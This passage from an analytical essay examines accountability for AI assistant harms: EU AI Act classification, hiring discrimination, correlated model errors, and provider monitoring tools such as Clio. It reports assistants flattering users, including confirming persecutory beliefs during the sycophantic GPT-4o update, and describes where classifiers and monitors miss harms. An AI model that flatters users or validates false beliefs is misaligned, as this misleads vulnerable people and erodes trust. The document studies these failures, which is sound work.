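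Later work has tried to divide responsibility along the chain more precisely. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, distinguishes companies that provide a base model, those that train it further, those that build it into a product, and those that use the result. Percy and d'Avila Garcez propose that each party in the chain vouch for its own contribution. Model companies would supply documentation and test results, application developers would rely on these through contracts, and independent auditors would check the claims.

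This could work well for a screening vendor, which has a contract with the model company and has paying clients. It is a poor fit for a manager who clicked through a chat product's standard terms, because the employer's purchasing and legal departments were not involved. Percy and d'Avila Garcez write of an informal AI economy in which employees use language models in ways that are "undisclosed or untracked", and ask how anyone could hold people accountable in it. Their wider answer is for official bodies, users and volunteers to monitor outcomes. In hiring, that would mean watching who gets jobs, whatever software helped to choose them.

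### Duties tied to an intended purpose

The AI Act applies its strictest duties for AI systems based on what a system is for. Its list of high-risk uses includes recruitment, credit scoring and marking exams. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system's intended purpose is the use its provider intends, as described in the instructions, sales material and technical documents.

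The rule suits a dedicated screening tool because the tool's purpose is stated. The provider can test it for that purpose before selling it, and the employer knows from the start which duties come with it.

A general assistant has no such label. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report by a Brussels think tank, warns that the purpose and risk class of general-purpose systems can be harder to discern. The Commission's draft, published in May 2026, would classify an assistant by how its provider describes it. If the provider presents it as "broadly applicable across a generality of contexts and functions" and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the assistant would count as high-risk. Excluding recruitment in the terms of service would not be enough if the advertising promotes that use.

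The law firm DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026) interprets this as, in effect, a presumption that broadly marketed assistants have high-risk purposes. It notes that many providers mention recruitment and other sensitive uses in their marketing. Under the draft, a provider therefore has two options.

The provider can keep the broad description and accept that its assistant is high-risk. The employer would then be an ordinary deployer, with duties to keep logs and inform applicants, which is probably better for detecting harm. But the provider would have to show that the assistant was fit for every use on the Act's list that it had not excluded. Ranking CVs, marking exams and judging creditworthiness each need their own test data and measure of accuracy. The provider of a single-purpose tool can do this work once, but the provider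 of a general assistant would have to repeat it for much of the list.

Alternatively, the provider can clearly exclude those uses in all its materials. The assistant is then not high-risk, and responsibility may pass to the user. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on a provider's duties. On a strict reading, the manager's question could make the employer the provider of a high-risk recruitment system. The employer would then have to produce technical documentation and assess whether the system met the Act's requirements, even if it had no access to the model's internals and wanted to use the model for only one afternoon.

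It is unclear whether typing a question into a chat window amounts to changing a system's purpose. DLA Piper says the user of a multi-purpose tool defines its purpose by deciding what to do with it. That seems to conflict with the Act's definition, which refers to the provider's intention. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which may resolve this. The draft on high-risk systems is not binding either, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026*, a blog post by a compliance software company, reports that the Commission promised a final version by the end of 2026.

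Cobbe and colleagues objected to this rule when the Act was still a proposal. They argued that it would make the new provider responsible for training and testing it had no part in, while the company that built the model would have no obligations. They expected some new providers to pretend to comply, since none could do so properly and the Act relies heavily on companies assessing themselves.

The law as amended in 2026 partly addresses the objection. The original provider must cooperate with whoever takes over its duties, supply sufficient technical documentation, disclose known limitations and how the system fails, and give access for testing. A provider that refuses can be fined. But none of this applies if the original provider has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A provider that excludes recruitment from its assistant's permitted uses therefore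 owes the employer no documents, and the objection still applies almost in full to the manager in the example.

A defender of the rule could reply that it is meant to discourage casual use rather than help employers comply. The rule makes such use so burdensome that a careful employer will forbid it and buy a proper screening tool, which restores the logs and notices. That aim is reasonable and may succeed in large companies with legal departments, but the rule does nothing about a manager who ignores the ban or an employer too small to have heard of the rule.

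The timetable weakens the rule further. The amendment moved the start of the duties for recruitment and the other listed uses from August 2026 to December 2027. The duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, moved from August 2027 to August 2028. One reason was that the technical standards were late. Only one of the standards for high-risk systems had come out by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that Parliament has since updated.

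The duties do not apply to systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A screening tool that an employer buys in 2027 and never upgrades could therefore remain exempt for years. If an assistant receives a new model every few months, somebody will have to decide which updates are significant.

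### Can the duty stay with the user?

One simpler view is that regulators should look at the results and leave the employer to find the cause. Employers, clinicians and firms had legal duties long before chat assistants existed, and most of those duties don't depend on the tool. An employer that turns women away because of their sex breaks discrimination law whether the preference came from a prejudiced manager, a screening tool or ChatGPT. Faegre Drinker's *Draft Commission guidelines on high risk AI*, a law firm's advice to employers, says that AI tools can create risks under employment law when their output influences recruitment or dismissal. The AI Act also lets EU countries keep or introduce laws that protect workers better, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

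In hiring, an employer normally has the 300 applications in an inbox and knows whom it interviewed. If it also knows the applicants' sex, it can calculate selection rates for men and women across its whole process, even if nobody admits to using an assistant. If one rate is much lower than the other, the employer has a reason to ask its managers how they drew up their shortlists.

Ordinary law can also work well when the person harmed was using the assistant. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer, Jake Moffatt, after a chatbot on its website gave him wrong information about claiming a reduced fare for bereaved travellers. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that it was not responsible for what the chatbot told him. But Moffatt knew he had spoken to a chatbot and had kept a screenshot, while a rejected applicant does not know that an assistant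 was involved and has no record of what it wrote.

Medicine falls between the two. Suppose a doctor asks an assistant about a dose and prescribes the wrong amount it gives. The dose is in the patient's record, so a patient who falls ill can seek compensation even if nobody knows the assistant was involved, because the doctor is responsible for the prescription whatever its source. But the hospital may record an ordinary mistake by the doctor and arrange training, while the assistant keeps giving other doctors the same wrong answer.

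Discrimination is harder, because the applicant has to suspect it first. If a claimant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, EU law requires the employer to prove that there was none, but those facts are difficult to obtain. A German company twice rejected Galina Meister, a software developer, without an interview. She wanted to know whether it had hired someone else and on what grounds. In 2012 the Court of Justice held that EU law gave her no right to that information, although a complete refusal to provide any could count against the employer. An applicant who doesn't know that an assistant ranked the CVs is in an even weaker position, because she doesn't know what to ask for.

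Data protection law also lets people ask an organisation who has received their personal data. Cobbe and colleagues note that the Court of Justice has confirmed a right to the recipients' identities. If the organisation doesn't know who they are, it may give only broad categories. An employer that bought a screening product could name the vendor. But if a manager pasted the CVs into a general assistant through a personal account, the employer might reply in good faith that no AI company had received them, and the applicant would have little reason to doubt it.

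Public authorities also depend on records. Under the 2026 amendment, equality bodies can go through the market surveillance authority to obtain documents that exist because of the AI Act. For a dedicated tool, these could include its technical documentation and test results. An employer that never realised it had a high-risk system will not have prepared any such documents.

Liability gives employers a reason to find out what their managers are doing, but it can also discourage them from looking. A saved conversation in which a manager asks for "someone without family commitments" would be powerful evidence for a rejected applicant, so an employer may prefer to keep records only briefly and ask few questions. New York's employers had a similar reason not to publish their audits. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview says existing laws provide some protection but not enough, and gives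 hiring as an example of a decision where it can be hard to tell whether AI has unfairly disadvantaged someone.

An employer that does want to know can pay for a business version of an assistant, tell managers to use only that, and keep the conversations. The manager's chat would then be somewhat closer to the middle column of the table, because the employer would have the prompts, CVs and dates and could match them with its interview lists. The employer would still need a way to find the few conversations about hiring among thousands on other subjects, and a manager could avoid being recorded by using a personal phone.

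## Does a shared model hide harm or make it easier to see?

An employer could save every conversation its managers have with an assistant and still have too few to notice a rare fault. The provider runs the same model for all its customers, so it is much better placed to notice one. But the customers also share the model's mistakes, so a person wrongly turned away by one customer may be turned away by all the others.

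### Pooling rare cases

Suppose a model has a fault that harms someone once in every 50,000 uses, and 1,000 organisations use the model 5,000 times each. Each organisation would expect an average of 0.1 cases. About 905 would see no cases, about 90 would see one, and perhaps five would see two or more. An organisation with a single case cannot tell that its case is part of a pattern, and may well blame bad luck or a careless employee. Somebody who could see all 5 million uses would expect about 100 cases and would almost never find fewer than 70.

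With a shared model, the provider can also fix a fault once for all of the 1,000 organisations. If each had used a different system with its own rare fault, there would have been 1,000 faults to fix, and hardly anyone would have seen the same fault twice.

This calculation holds only if the provider recognises every case. If nine out of ten cases look like ordinary conversations, the expected number of recognisable cases falls to ten, and the provider still has to find those ten among 5 million uses. That requires a way to analyse conversation records on that scale.

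Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, suggest that sharing an algorithm may make discrimination easier to detect. If all employers rank candidates with one algorithm, an investigator can trace hiring outcomes directly to that ranking. If each employer has its own algorithm, the outcomes depend on how the different rankings interact, and even on which employer hires first.

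But pooled figures can also hide a problem. For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) obtained the records of pymetrics, a company that screened job applicants with online games. The records covered about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. For each application, a model either recommended the applicant or did not, and employers were unlikely to consider anyone without a recommendation.

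Across all the records, the models recommended 58.3% of White applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes the four-fifths test. But when the researchers examined each position separately, about 11% of the positions with enough data failed the test for Black applicants, by margins too large to attribute to chance. Those positions received 26% of all applications from Black applicants. The researchers compare this to recommending only men as doctors and only women as nurses, which could look fair when the two jobs are combined.

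The researchers needed both the central records and the position each application was for to discover this. A provider of a general assistant would find it much harder to sort its records by position, because a chat about five CVs may not mention the employer or the position.

### When every system fails the same person

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) defines algorithmic monoculture as many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. Hiring has moved some way towards this. By May 2023, more than 60% of the Fortune 100 used algorithms from one vendor, HireVue, though a vendor may build different models for different clients.

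Kleinberg and Raghavan showed that monoculture can do damage that no single firm would notice. In their model, two firms hire one person each, choosing in random order. Each firm can rank the candidates using its own staff or a shared algorithm, which is more accurate. Under certain conditions, each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other firm does, yet the two people they hire are worse on average than if both had relied on their staff. This can happen because, when both use the algorithm, the second firm chooses from the same list, with the same mistakes, instead of making a fresh judgement. A firm that compared the algorithm with its own staff would correctly conclude that the algorithm was better, and the loss would appear only in the two firms' combined results.

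Monoculture could also concentrate the harm on particular people. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, proposed a way to measure this, which they call outcome homogenisation. They take the share of people whom every system fails and divide it by the share one would expect if the systems failed independently:

*H* = P(all *k* systems fail the same person) ÷ (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₖ)

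Here *p*₁ is the first system's failure rate, *p*₂ the second's, and so on. A value of 1 means that the systems fail the same people as often as chance would predict, and a higher value means that they do so more often.

Suppose 1,000 qualified people apply to the same three employers, and each employer wrongly rejects 20% of them. If the errors are independent, all three employers reject 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of the applicants, or eight people. If the employers use the same model and make identical errors, all three reject the same 200 people, 25 times as many. In both cases, each employer's own audit would show that it wrongly rejected 200 qualified applicants. Even if all three audits were accurate and public, they wouldn't show whether eight people or 200 were rejected by every employer.

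The ratio can mislead readers who don't also look at how many people are affected. If each employer wrongly rejected only 1% of applicants and all made the same errors, the ratio would be 10,000, but only ten people would be wrongly rejected by every employer. The researchers wanted a measure that would not simply track accuracy, so that it would still detect a small number of people whom every system fails when the systems are accurate overall.

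Calculating the ratio requires following individuals from one employer to the next. Employers rarely share such records, and privacy law may prevent it. Another version of the ratio compares groups, which doesn't require linking individuals but can miss a lot.

### Experiments with shared data and shared models

The 2022 experiments tested whether systems built from the same components tend to fail the same people, counting a wrong prediction as a failure. The researchers first tested shared training data, using records such as 1,000 German credit contracts and a US census survey of 3.6 million people. From the survey, they trained separate models to predict whether someone had a job, whether they had health insurance, and how their income compared with the poverty line. They trained the models either on the same people's records or on separate samples from the same population.

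Models trained on the same records generally failed the same people more often than models trained on different records, although there were exceptions. Error rates were almost identical in the two conditions, so checking accuracy alone would not have revealed the difference. In the census data, the effect was stronger for individuals than for racial groups, for which the ratio stayed close to 1. An audit that compares racial groups could therefore miss people whom every system fails for some other reason.

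Sharing a model gave mixed results. The researchers adapted general image and text models to several tasks, such as spotting earrings or necklaces in photographs of celebrities. They compared probing, which leaves the general model unchanged and trains a simple classifier on top of it, with fine-tuning, which adjusts the whole model for each task. Probing led to more shared failures than fine-tuning with both images and text, though for text the researchers could only compare results by gender because the datasets had no individuals in common.

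With images, however, models that the researchers trained from scratch shared the most failures, the opposite of what they had expected. They suggest that the general model was less likely to pick up the peculiarities of the celebrity photographs because it had learned from a much wider range of pictures.

A vendor that sends CVs to a general model with fixed instructions leaves the model unchanged, as probing does. That might make shared failures more likely, but the experiments did not test instructions and used models far less capable than today's. One method in the experiments changed less than 0.1% of the text model's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) but led to about as many shared failures as fine-tuning all of them. How much of a model its users share is therefore a poor guide to how often they will fail the same people.

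The pymetrics records later allowed a test on real applicants, because each person had one identifier across all employers. Of those who applied to four positions, 10% were recommended for none of them. The models rejected 41.8% of applications on average, so if the four decisions were independent, only about 3% of these applicants would be rejected every time, though this rough figure ignores differences between positions. Of the 522 people who applied to exactly ten positions, 4%, or about 20 people, were recommended for none. That group is small, but the researchers found more complete rejections than chance would predict at every number of applications. They found no such excess in an earlier experiment in which other researchers sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US firms that probably had few screening vendors in common.

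The pymetrics study's main weakness is that the researchers had no independent measure of how good the applicants were, so they could not tell which rejections were mistakes. But they could run 939 applicants through 495 of the company's models to see what would have happened if everyone had applied everywhere, which is impossible with human recruiters. Every applicant would have received at least 52 recommendations. People do not apply everywhere, however, and in a more realistic simulation an applicant needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected every time below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

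### Does monoculture leave more people without jobs?

Hedden and Raghavan think critics have exaggerated the danger of exclusion. Suppose 100 people apply to 90 firms that have one job each. Ten people will be left without a job whether or not the firms share an algorithm. If the firms do share one, the first hires the top candidate, the second hires the next best, and so on, so a candidate rejected by one firm can still be hired by another.

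The result is different in the example of the three employers because each employer accepts everyone above a fixed standard. When the errors are independent, more people receive at least one acceptance, but they can all get jobs only if there are more jobs. Hedden and Raghavan see no reason to expect that using different algorithms would create more jobs. They also doubt that passing the screening stage is worth much to someone who does not get the job.

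A shared algorithm may still leave different people without jobs, and the harm would be worse if they all belonged to one racial group. Hedden and Raghavan reply that the risk depends on which algorithms are available. If every algorithm ranked some group at the bottom, sharing one would exclude that group, while using a mixture might allow some of its members to be hired. If no algorithm were that biased, sharing one could never exclude a whole group, but a mixture occasionally could, because a person whom every algorithm ranks second may still not get a job.

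This is a good reply for hiring, but it depends on the number of jobs being fixed. The number of correct diagnoses isn't fixed, so if the assistants that doctors use all miss the same disease, no other patient gains a correct diagnosis. Hedden and Raghavan leave medicine and criminal justice to future work. They also accept that strict monoculture would probably exclude more people where everyone can choose the same winner, as with film awards. Much of what people ask a general assistant, such as what a symptom means or how to fill in a tax form, is more like diagnosis than hiring.

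The objection they find most compelling is that sharing an algorithm can keep employers from learning about its mistakes. Employers usually discover that an algorithm has underrated someone only if one of them hires that person anyway. When firms use different algorithms, one may hire a candidate whom another turned down, and if the candidate does well, that is evidence that the other firm made a mistake. A candidate rejected by a shared algorithm may never get the chance to prove it wrong.

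Hedden and Raghavan simulated 200 rounds of hiring from a pool of 100 candidates. Separate algorithms led to better hires than a single algorithm of similar quality and left fewer candidates misjudged at the end. A single algorithm that combined all the information in the separate ones led to the best hires, but they are unsure whether anyone could build one in practice. The simulations assume that every firm learns how well the others' recruits perform, but firms rarely disclose this.

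### Language models that make the same mistakes

Models from different companies may still make the same mistakes, so using several of them may not avoid monoculture. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies, which suggests that the problem may grow as models improve.

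The researchers also had 20 models score real CVs against job descriptions, and used the scores to simulate hiring. Each firm interviewed its top 25% of applicants. If 20 firms had chosen applicants independently, about 0.3% of applicants would have received no interview. When each firm used a model picked at random from the 20, about 20% received no interview. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, since all the firms were filling the same kind of post.

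When the researchers instead gave each firm one job to fill, the results were closer to Hedden and Raghavan's view. Applicants who found a job were more likely to get one they wanted when all the firms used the same model, because the favoured applicants had several offers to choose from.

Shared mistakes also make it harder to use one model to check another. A developer may have a second model grade the first one's answers, but a grader that makes the same mistake will mark a wrong answer as correct. Kim and colleagues found that graders overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the grader's own company.

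Asking several models and taking the majority answer has the same weakness. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a legal question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority often chose a different answer. A lawyer who took agreement between models as a sign of reliability would have been misled on many of the questions the majority got wrong.

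Shared training data can produce such blind spots. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, asked when several models trained on one dataset can avoid all failing the same person. Retraining with different random choices can help if the error came from random choices made during training, but not if a small group is missing from the data. If the group makes up one in 1,000 people and the dataset has 1,000 records, there is a 37% chance that the data include nobody from the group. Every model may then fail the group's members while remaining accurate overall. With three separate datasets of that size, the chance that all three miss the group is about 5%. These mathematical results concern simple classifiers and do not show how often large language models fail in this way.

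### The GPT-4o update

The sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 reached all of ChatGPT's users within about two days. OpenAI's first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, put weekly users at 500 million and admitted that the company had given too much weight to short-term feedback in training the update. Its second account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explained why the company had not caught the fault before release.

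The update combined several changes, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The new version generally did well on OpenAI's standard tests. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users while the rest kept the old one, and those who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. By OpenAI's account, the hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, as some of them were more concerned about the change in tone and style. The company had no specific test for sycophancy before release, even though staff had been discussing the risk for a while. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response than to the testers'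 concerns, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Four of them said that users in an A/B test were more likely to return daily to one version of ChatGPT. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had warned that this version was too prone to prolong conversations and flatter people.

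The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained publicly almost immediately. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

The episode supports the view that a shared model makes harm easier to detect. Everyone received the change at the same time, so users could compare the new replies with the previous week's and find others who had noticed the same thing. One repair then reached all of them within about a day. If 1,000 companies had each run their own chatbot with this fault, some would probably still have been using the faulty version months later.

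But OpenAI was the central observer, and its pooled figures before the release wrongly supported going ahead. A larger A/B test would have reduced the effect of chance but would not have corrected this error, because the ratings measured whether people liked the replies, and the model's fault was telling people what they liked to hear.

The repair was also incomplete. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the version OpenAI restored, from late March, was itself sycophantic. That March, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders had received puzzling emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no one ever had. OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or distress, and it did not replace the default model until August.

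The two reporters found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. They do not say how many were using the restored version, and their count cannot show how much the chatbot contributed to each crisis.

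## How can a provider find unexpected harms in millions of conversations?

A provider can search its conversation records for a harm it already knows about. After GPT-4o's trouble with flattery, for example, any provider would know to look for it. The provider could have a language model mark every reply that fits a description of flattery. A program that sorts items into preset categories like this is called a classifier, and the provider can use its counts to track a known harm from week to week. But a classifier for flattery would not detect that an assistant had started to recommend the wrong dose of a medicine.

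A provider can find harms that nobody has named by grouping similar conversations and looking at what the groups contain. This takes more interpretation than using a classifier, because most groups are harmless and the size of a group doesn't show whether anyone was hurt. Grouping works best alongside a classifier, which can count how often a problem occurs once grouping has revealed it.

### How Clio works

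*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that Anthropic, which makes the Claude assistant, built to group its own conversation records. Users send Claude millions of messages a day, far more than staff could read, and many are private or distressing.

Clio starts with a sample of conversations, often about a million, and records several attributes of each, such as its language and number of messages. For attributes that require reading the conversation, a small language model answers a question like "What task is the model being asked to perform in this conversation?" in a sentence or two. It is instructed to leave out names and other identifying details.

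Another model then turns each answer into a list of 768 numbers, called an embedding, so that answers with similar meanings get similar numbers. A standard algorithm, k-means, uses these numbers to divide the conversations into clusters, sometimes thousands. Because Clio compares meanings rather than words, it can group two requests that share hardly any words.

A larger model writes a title and a two-sentence description for each cluster. The model reads 50 randomly chosen summaries from the cluster and 50 from just outside it, so that the description covers what sets the cluster apart. It also arranges the clusters into a hierarchy, so staff can start with a few dozen broad topics and work down to narrower ones.

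Before most staff can see the results, Clio drops every cluster with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. Another model then removes any remaining descriptions that contain private details. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49 at 2024 prices, so cost is not much of an obstacle.

Clio can find groups of conversations that nobody at Anthropic thought to look for, but it can only group them by the answers to questions that staff chose to ask. In the hiring example, managers' requests to rank applicants could form a cluster. But if Claude ranked women lower than equally good men, the cluster's description would probably not mention it, because the pattern isn't visible in any single conversation. To find it, staff would have to ask two more questions about each conversation, what sex the applicant appeared to be and what Claude recommended,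 and compare the answers.

### Testing it

Tamkin and colleagues checked each stage by hand. Reviewers compared 200 conversations with their summaries and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. Most of the inaccurate summaries were of long conversations on several topics and left some topics out. On average, about 3% of the conversations in a cluster did not clearly belong there.

The researchers also generated 19,476 artificial conversations in 15 languages on 20 known topics. Clio assigned 94% of them to the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. Its accuracy fell to 84% on a similar set about harmful topics, such as making illegal drugs. The researchers attributed the drop partly to Claude's evasiveness about such topics, which affected both the sorting and the quality of the test conversations.

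These results are good, and they show that Clio can recover large, distinct topics. But each of the 20 ordinary topics had nearly 1,000 conversations, so the test doesn't show whether Clio would notice a fault that appeared in only ten, which is the ability that matters most for finding unexpected harms.

### What Anthropic found

Clio's clearest successes involved misuse that no single conversation would have revealed. For example, it grouped requests for search-engine keywords on the same topic from many accounts. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules on its own, but an investigation showed that the accounts were working together to produce spam, and Anthropic removed them. Staff also used Clio to find a network of accounts using the same elaborate prompt for sexually explicit role-play, and several accounts reselling access to Claude.

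Before the US elections of November 2024, Anthropic staff ran Clio on conversations about politics. Most of the election activity they removed was ordinary campaign work, such as writing campaign material, which Anthropic's rules forbid. In these published cases, the company was mostly enforcing its own rules. The cases are good evidence that grouping conversations helps catch coordinated users, but weaker evidence that it can find people the assistant has harmed.

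Clio also revealed mistakes in Anthropic's existing classifiers. The researchers had Claude rate how concerning each of 500,000 conversations was, from 1 to 5, and compared the average rating in each cluster with the share that the classifiers had flagged. The two mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71. Where they disagreed, the classifiers had sometimes raised false alarms, for example about people asking for help with their CVs (possibly because CVs are full of personal details) and players discussing the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures. The classifiers had also missed many translations of explicit text, and had flagged only 31% of the conversations in a cluster of unrestrained role-play on sensitive themes.

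The comparison uses Claude's ratings as the ground truth. These agreed well with human ratings on 200 conversations, but if Claude and the classifiers overlook the same harm, both will give it a low score and the comparison won't detect it.

### Similar tools and outside users

Other large providers have comparable systems, described in *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026), a study of their privacy. Microsoft's system summarises and clusters conversations much as Clio does, and Microsoft's researchers used it to study health questions put to the Copilot assistant. OpenAI's system removes identifying details and sorts conversations with five classifiers that have up to 333 preset labels each. OpenAI publishes only results that cover at least 100 users. Google's ATLAS also removes personal details and assigns conversations to categories, though it is unclear whether it writes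 free-form summaries as an intermediate step. Preset labels are safer for privacy because they leave little room for personal details, but this also makes them unlikely to reveal unexpected harms.

Anthropic has since renamed Clio "Anthropic Insights" and let outsiders use it. According to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), three research groups each used it to study their own questions in about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. The groups came from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. They received only cluster descriptions and percentages, not the conversations. The Stanford group found that in more than half of the conversations it studied, people delegated tasks that affect others or are hard to undo. Many of the people affected by Claude's answers are therefore likely not the users themselves.

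The pilot also showed how easily a badly worded question can produce a false pattern. The language model answers every question about every conversation, even when the question doesn't apply, and Anthropic found the resulting errors hard to catch because nobody reads the original conversations. The outside groups tried their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, but some questions that worked there produced misleading categories when applied to Claude's users. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which the model is asked about users' attitudes to running. If a user had only wanted book recommendations, the model might answer that this person dislikes running and prefers sedentary activities.

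If a question asks what went wrong in each conversation, the model analysing them will find a problem in every one, including the majority in which nothing went wrong. Anthropic therefore recommends including an answer such as "nothing notable". It also warns that cluster descriptions can overstate safety problems, partly because the instructions for writing them favour clear descriptions of harmful behaviour. Providers should investigate an alarming description before treating it as a finding.

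### Looking for harm to users' judgement

The most thorough published search for harm with these methods examined how assistants affect their users' judgement. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for disempowerment in 1.5 million Claude conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. By their definition, an assistant disempowers people if it leads them to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that are not really their own, or act against their values. Losing a skill doesn't count by itself, so someone who has GPS but can no longer navigate by the stars is not disempowered.

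The study combined grouping with classification. To develop their categories, the researchers had a model summarise conversations with attention to power and dependence, clustered the summaries, and added their own reasoning. They had already decided to look for disempowerment, but they used the conversations to help decide which forms to count. A team worried about medical errors would have drawn different categories from the same records.

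The analysis had four stages. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first screened out conversations with little bearing on the subject, such as purely technical ones, and those where the user had malicious aims. That left 110,233 conversations, about 7% of the original set. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated three kinds of distortion in each one as none, mild, moderate or severe. It also rated four conditions that might make distortion more likely: treating the assistant as an authority, emotional attachment to it, dependence on it, and vulnerability, such as a mental health crisis. Next, Opus summarised what the user and the assistant had done. Finally, the researchers clustered these summaries and had a model describe the clusters, as in Clio.

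| | Reality distortion | Value judgement distortion | Action distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What could happen** | The user comes to believe something false. | The assistant's moral judgement replaces the user's. | The assistant makes or scripts a personal decision in a way that goes against the user's values. |
| **Most common form** | The assistant agrees with and praises what the user already believes. | The assistant judges somebody's character. | The assistant writes complete messages for the user to send. |
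| **Severe potential** | 0.076% of conversations | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | Between 0.01% and 0.076% |
| **Signs that it happened** | 0.048% of conversations | None found | 0.018% of conversations |

A 0.076% rate of severe potential for reality distortion is about 1,140 of the 1.5 million conversations. Sharma and colleagues calculate that an assistant with the same rate and 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily. Severe vulnerability was more common, at about one conversation in 300, but it describes the user's situation rather than anything Claude did.

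These averages combine subjects with very different rates. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion. The figure was about 5% for health and for society and culture, and below 1% for software development, which made up around 40% of all use. A provider could therefore halve its overall rate by attracting more programmers, even if conversations about relationships became no safer.

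In the severe cases of reality distortion, Claude agreed with the user more often than it invented facts, which it seldom did. Some users believed that relatives, colleagues or intelligence services were persecuting them, and Claude answered with words such as "CONFIRMED" and treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof. In most clusters of this kind, the distortion grew as the conversation went on.

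Possible false beliefs were most often about what other people thought or felt. When Claude tells a user that her partner is a narcissist, this affects the partner, who will probably never see the conversation. Some users appear to have ended relationships based on such judgements.

The researchers also noticed a mistake in their own classifier only because they grouped the conversations it flagged and read the descriptions of the groups. They had asked it to find users who treated Claude as a master, but one of the largest groups consisted of users who made Claude call *them* master. From the ratings alone, the researchers would have counted these users as submissive.

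### Potential harm and actual harm

Most of the study's rates measure the potential for disempowerment. A transcript can show that Claude wrote a break-up message, but not whether the message expressed what the user wanted or whether they sent it. The researchers therefore also searched for signs that a distortion had occurred, which they call actualised disempowerment. For beliefs, they looked for users who had adopted a false idea or acted on it, for example by confronting a supposed conspirator. For actions, they looked mainly for regret. Some users who had sent messages drafted by Claude came back to write "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their intuition.

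Sharma and colleagues think these rates are probably a lower bound. A user who regrets a message may never mention it to Claude, or may do so in a new conversation, which the study would not have linked to the old one. People who still believe a false idea have no reason to report it, and most of those in the reality distortion group still believed it. The study found no actualised distortion of value judgements, but someone who has adopted another's moral views may take years to notice, or never notice.

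This reasoning assumes that the conversations the study flagged did involve harm. The researchers adjusted the instructions for detecting actualised harm until the results matched their own judgement on a handful of examples, which is a weak basis for measuring something that occurs in fewer than one conversation in 2,000. False alarms would raise the measured rate, counteracting the undercount from users who don't mention the harm they experienced.

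The test of the main ratings was larger, but still small. One person rated 50 conversations on all seven scales, which gave 350 ratings. Opus chose the same level 74% of the time and was within one level 96% of the time. Being within one level is not very demanding on a four-level scale, because a rater who always answered "mild" would manage it whenever the human had not chosen "severe". Mistakes of one level can also change the headline rates, which count severe cases but not moderate ones. All 50 conversations were in English, so the test doesn't show how well the ratings work in other languages.

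On a separate set of 5,000 conversations, the first screening stage also discarded about 12% of those in which the full analysis found moderate or severe potential for distortion. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their figures are imprecise. The large differences between subjects are more reliable than the exact rates, because errors alone are unlikely to have made relationship advice look many times riskier than programming.

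The study examined each conversation separately, so it could not detect dependence that built up across chats over several months. It also covered only consumer use of Claude, in a week when 62% of conversations used Claude Sonnet 4.5. Another company's assistant may flatter its users more or less, and may attract different people. The researchers have published their classifier instructions so that other providers can run the same analysis.

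### Harms that users approve of

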